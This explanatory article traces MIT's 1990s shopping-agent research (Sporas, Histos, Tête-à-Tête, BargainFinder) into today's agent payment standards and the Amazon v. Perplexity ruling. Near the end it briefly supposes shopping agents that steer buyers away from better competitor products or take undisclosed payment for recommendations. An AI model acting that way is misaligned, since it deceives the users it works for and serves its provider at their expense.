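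For example, let D be 3,000 and θ be 10, and ignore the damping. A trader with a reputation of 1,500 gains 100 points from a perfect rating by someone with a reputation of 2,000, but only 10 from someone with a reputation of 200. Recent behaviour matters more than it did in the Better Business Bureau. Ten terrible ratings in a row from people with reputations of 2,000 would take a trader from 2,700 down to about 1,500, however many good ratings had come before. Sporas also counts only the latest rating between any two people, so two friends cannot raise their reputations by praising each other repeatedly.

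The group tested Sporas with simulated traders, including one who behaved well until reaching a high reputation and then began to cheat. Simulations can show how quickly the formula reacts to bad ratings, but not whether real people will give honest ratings, or any at all. Rating was optional on Kasbah@MIT.

This protection puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage, because they start with the same reputation as a known cheat. If most owners set a cutoff above the minimum, new users would struggle to make the deals they needed to improve their reputations. That would have been a serious drawback for a site like Kasbah@MIT, which was already short of traders.

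Histos, the second system, gives a different answer depending on who is asking. It treats ratings as a network, with a link from each person to everyone they have rated, and looks for chains of links from the person asking to the stranger. It then averages the ratings that people at the end of those chains gave the stranger, giving more weight to those whom the asker has reason to trust:

R_k = D × Σ(R_j × W_jk) / ΣR_j

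Here R_k is the stranger's reputation, W_jk is the rating that person j gave the stranger, and R_j is person j's own reputation as seen by the asker. Suppose Ann rated a seller 0.6 and Bob rated the same seller 0.9. The seller's reputation is then 0.7 of the maximum for a buyer who trusts Ann twice as much as Bob, and 0.8 for a buyer who trusts Bob twice as much as Ann.

Zacharia and Maes (2000), in *Trust Management Through Reputation Mechanisms*, describe Histos and Sporas as complementary. Histos makes it harder for a group of cheats to fool outsiders by praising each other, because their ratings count for little unless someone the buyer trusts has vouched for them. But it needs enough past deals to connect one trader to another. Kasbah@MIT had so few transactions that most pairs of traders would have had no such connection, and a buyer would have had to rely on a general score such as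 Sporas.

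## What did Maes expect buying agents to change, and has it happened?

By 1998 Maes's group expected agents to change much more than the trade in second-hand books and CDs. Guttman and colleagues surveyed the shopping agents of the day, including those built elsewhere, and predicted that agents would eventually change how businesses dealt with each other and make markets highly efficient. Shopping agents have since become capable enough that Amazon has gone to court over one, but highly efficient markets are still a long way off.

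### The six stages of a purchase

Guttman and colleagues sorted the agents using a model of consumer buying behaviour that divides a purchase into six stages. They took the model from marketing research but made negotiation a separate stage, which traditional models had not done.

| Stage | What happens | Agents in 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Need identification | The buyer notices a need | A few alert services, such as Amazon's "Eyes" |
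| Product brokering | The buyer decides what to buy | PersonaLogic, Firefly, Tête-à-Tête |
| Merchant brokering | The buyer decides whom to buy it from | BargainFinder, Jango, Kasbah, Tête-à-Tête |
| Negotiation | The two sides settle the terms | AuctionBot, Kasbah, Tête-à-Tête |
| Purchase and delivery | The buyer pays and receives the goods | None |
| Product service and evaluation | The seller provides support, and the buyer judges the purchase | Kasbah's Better Business Bureau |

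Shoppers told PersonaLogic which features they wanted, and it removed the products that failed their firm requirements and ranked the rest. Firefly found people whose ratings of music or books resembled the shopper's and recommended other things those people had liked, using a method that Upendra Shardanand and Maes had published in 1995. AuctionBot, from the University of Michigan, let users set up auctions and write their own bidding agents.

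At first the group thought agents were best suited to the three middle stages of buying. By 1999 it had added need identification, because a program could anticipate repetitive purchases such as an office's paper supplies.

Guttman and colleagues also proposed four tests of whether a job suits an agent: how much time or money automation would save, how easily the buyer can state their preferences, how much harm a poor decision would do, and what the buyer would lose by missing an opportunity. Finding the cheapest copy of a particular CD does well on the first three, since an agent needs only the title and a mistake costs a few dollars. Choosing a gift is harder, because the giver may not be able to describe what they want. For the last test, Guttman and colleagues gave the example of new job adverts, which a busy person could easily miss.

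The tests can conflict. Comparing cars takes a lot of time, which is a reason to use an agent, but a bad choice is expensive, which is a reason not to. Guttman and colleagues did not explain how to weigh one test against another. Buyers could let an agent find and compare the cars but make the final choice themselves.

### The shops that blocked BargainFinder

BargainFinder, built by Andersen Consulting, was the first agent to compare prices online. A shopper named a CD, and BargainFinder looked up its price at nine online shops. A third of the shops blocked BargainFinder's requests because they did not want to compete on price alone, and it compared nothing else. An equal number of little-known shops asked to be included. Shoppers therefore saw the lowest price only among the shops willing to be compared.

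BargainFinder sent all its requests from one central site, which a shop could recognise and refuse. The original version of Jango got round the blocking by sending requests from each shopper's own web browser, so they looked like visits from ordinary customers. Moukas and colleagues concluded that agents would read any catalogue a shop put online "whether merchants want them to or not".

Both agents also had to find the price on a page designed for people. Andersen's programmers wrote separate instructions for each shop and had to revise them whenever the shop changed its site. Jango could work out instructions from examples of a site's replies, but this worked only about half the time on sites chosen at random.

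### Bargaining over more than price

The group responded to the shops' complaint with Tête-à-Tête, which Guttman (1998) described in the thesis *Merchant Differentiation through Integrative Negotiation in Agent-mediated Electronic Commerce*. Guttman argued there that comparing prices was good enough for books and music but not for computers or cars. Guttman also cited simulations in which shops that differed only in price fell into endless price wars, but prices settled down when the shops differed in other ways too.

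Kasbah's agents had negotiated only over price, but Tête-à-Tête's also dealt with delivery, warranties, return policies and other terms. Someone shopping for a notebook computer first chose a profile, such as "Budget Conscious" or "Road Warrior", which filled in preferences they could adjust. The shopper's agent sent these preferences to the shops' sales agents, which replied with complete offers, each specifying a particular machine, a price and all the other terms.

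A shopper who was unhappy with the offers could change a preference. The shopper's agent sent the change to all the sales agents as a critique, and they could respond with counterproposals. This continued until the shopper accepted an offer or left. Tête-à-Tête needed more of the shopper's attention than Kasbah did, because the shopper had to read the offers and decide what to ask for next.

Each sales agent picked its best few versions of a product and sent only those to the shopper's agent. A notebook with eight features and three options for each has 6,561 possible versions, too many for the shopper's agent to check for every machine on sale.

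To rank the offers, the shopper's agent used multi-attribute utility theory, a method for comparing options that differ in several ways at once. It gave each feature a score u between 0 and 1, depending on where the offer fell within the range the shopper had set. Anything outside the range scored 0. It then weighted the scores and added them up:

V = w1 × u1 + w2 × u2 + … + wm × um, where wj = 1 − j/(m + 1)

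V is the offer's value, m is the number of features, and j is a feature's rank in importance to the shopper. Shoppers rank the features by dragging them up or down a list.

For example, suppose a shopper ranks price first, delivery second and warranty third. The shopper will consider prices from $1,500 to $2,500, delivery in 1 to 11 days, and a warranty of up to 5 years. Two shops offer the same notebook:

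| Feature | Weight | Shop A | Score | Shop B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.75 | $1,700 | 0.8 | $2,000 | 0.5 |
| Delivery | 0.50 | 9 days | 0.2 | 3 days | 0.8 |
| Warranty | 0.25 | 1 year | 0.2 | 4 years | 0.8 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.75 | | 0.975 |

A perfect offer would total 1.5, so Shop A's offer scores 50 percent of the ideal and Shop B's scores 65 percent. Shop B's offer ranks higher even though it costs $300 more and the shopper cares most about price.

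Now suppose the shopper decides they can wait at most 6 days. Shop A's delivery time is out of range, so its total falls to 43 percent, while Shop B's falls to 58. Shop A could counter by offering to deliver in 3 days for an extra $50. This would raise its total to 61 percent and put it ahead.

The ranges matter more than a shopper might realise. If the shopper in the example had set a top price of $2,000 instead of $2,500, the two original offers would have tied. A narrower price range makes each dollar count for more, so setting a high maximum also makes the agent give less weight to price.

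Shoppers also had to reveal more in Tête-à-Tête than in Kasbah, where agents did not disclose their limit prices. Tête-à-Tête gave the sales agents the shopper's whole price range. Guttman acknowledged that a shop could then charge one customer $4,000 and another $5,000 for the same machine, only because the second had named a higher maximum. He expected competition and the risk to a shop's reputation to discourage this. Hiding the price range was possible, but the sales agents needed it to choose which versions to propose.

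Guttman left user studies for later, including the most important one, a test of whether Tête-à-Tête made shoppers notice differences between shops. Without it, there is no evidence that real shoppers would have chosen Shop B.

### The forecast, and the position in 2003

Guttman and colleagues thought the greatest changes might come once industries agreed on standards for describing goods, services, buyers and sellers, and for secure payments. Agents would then reduce costs throughout the supply chain. Eventually, agents for businesses that had never dealt with each other would form temporary coalitions to bid for contracts or buy in bulk. At that point, markets would "approach perfect efficiency". They gave no dates, so the forecast is hard to prove wrong.

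Five years later, little of this had happened. In *Towards multi-agent electronic marketplaces* (2003), Kurbel and Loutchko reviewed existing systems and found them "still far away from real marketplaces". They listed Tête-à-Tête as unfinished and reported that it had turned into a commercial service, Frictionless Commerce, which still ranked products by the shopper's preferences. But the shops' terms were fixed, and nobody could make a counterproposal.

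Kurbel and Loutchko thought that full bargaining between shops and consumers was neither practical nor really necessary. They saw more need for it between businesses, where the two sides have equal standing and may have dozens of terms to settle. They also doubted that agents could be both clever and easy to understand, as the Kasbah group had wanted. An agent that bargains over many terms needs more complicated mathematics, which makes its strategy harder to explain to its owner.

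Simpler agents had done better. Kurbel and Loutchko counted eBay's automatic bidding as one of these. The bidder named a maximum, and eBay raised the bid by just enough to stay ahead, up to that maximum. It was even simpler than a Kasbah buying agent, since it had a limit price but no price curve.

### Standards for agents that pay

Since 2025, companies have been working on standards for purchase and delivery, the stage for which Guttman and colleagues had listed no agents. LaMontagne describes several of these standards in *AI Agents Want to Shop for You*, an article for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. In 2025 OpenAI announced the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which it developed with the payments company Stripe. The protocol lets people buy things without leaving ChatGPT.

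Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses digitally signed "mandates" that define what an agent may do, such as fill a basket or complete a purchase. A mandate limits the agent's authority, as the settings of a Kasbah agent did, but other parties to the sale can also verify the mandate.

These standards are still developing. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for authentication, announced two working groups with Google and Mastercard on payments by agents, as LaMontagne reports in *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*. Bob Hedges, a former chief data officer at Visa, told LaMontagne that companies were still negotiating whether and how existing rules on fraud and disputed payments should apply to agents.

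The standards now arriving are not quite the ones the group had in mind. Guttman and colleagues put a common way of describing goods near the top of their list because agents in the 1990s struggled to read ordinary web pages. Agents built on language models can use pages designed for people, so they depend less on shops agreeing how to describe a notebook computer. These agents have also started shopping before the industry has agreed how they should prove their authority to spend someone's money.

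### Amazon and Perplexity

The old dispute between shops and agents has also returned. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop on Amazon through the customer's account. In March 2026 Amazon won a preliminary injunction, a temporary court order, to keep the assistant out. Legal stays kept the order from taking effect, according to *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026). On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the order.

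Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the appeal depended on where the software ran. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Comet runs on the shopper's own machine and requests pages from Amazon as any browser would. The assistant sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The court therefore held that the shopper was accessing Amazon's computers and the assistant was only a tool. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

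Jango's makers had relied on much the same arrangement to get past the shops' blocks. By this reasoning, an agent that sent all its requests from a central site, as BargainFinder did, would be in a weaker legal position. Perplexity had also declined to use an identifier that would have let Amazon recognise and block its agent, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). But while Jango read public catalogues, Comet's assistant worked inside customers' password-protected accounts.

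According to FindLaw, Perplexity argued that Amazon objected less because of security than because shoppers would see fewer adverts. Amazon disputed this and said it was worried about a "degraded shopping experience". Either way, the complaint resembles that of the CD shops, which had objected to an agent that skipped everything on their sites except the price.

In August Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place. The case has gone back to the district court. Amazon can still set rules through its terms of service, and Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that the ruling leaves other legal claims open. So far the prediction by Moukas and colleagues has held up, at least under computer-crime law and for agents that run on the shopper's own machine.

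### Coalitions and efficient markets

There is less sign of temporary coalitions between agents. The partnerships that LaMontagne describes, such as Mastercard's with Microsoft, are between companies. Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets one agent find another and give it a task. Coalitions would need something like this, as well as a way for strangers' agents to agree on a joint bid and divide the proceeds.

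The prediction about efficiency has new supporters. LaMontagne summarises *The Coasean Singularity?*, in which MIT researchers including Peyman Shahidi and Ben Manning argue that agents could make searching, comparing and negotiating so easy that whole markets reorganise. They expect the effects to appear first where people already pay an intermediary, such as when renting a flat or buying insurance.

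But easier searching helps buyers only if the agent works for them. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that a shopping platform provides from agents that shoppers bring themselves. A platform's agent is convenient, but may never mention a competitor's product that would suit the buyer better. A shopper's own agent takes more effort to set up, and some shops may not accept it. Shahidi told LaMontagne that either kind could win, depending on what companies build and what regulators protect.

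In Tête-à-Tête, the shopper and the shop each had their own agent. Many of today's agents belong to AI companies, which may have other sources of income. Hedges warned that these companies could accept payment for recommending products without having to tell the user.

Tête-à-Tête also did not quite fit the forecast of perfect efficiency. In the standard economic model of a perfectly competitive market, sellers offer identical goods and none can charge more than the rest. Guttman wanted to help shops stand out, and accepted that this would let them charge more if buyers valued what they offered. Shop B's extra $300 is not a waste if the shopper wants quick delivery and a long warranty. But as shops differ in more ways, buyers depend more on agents to compare them. In Project Deal, people with weaker agents got worse prices but rated their deals just as fair.
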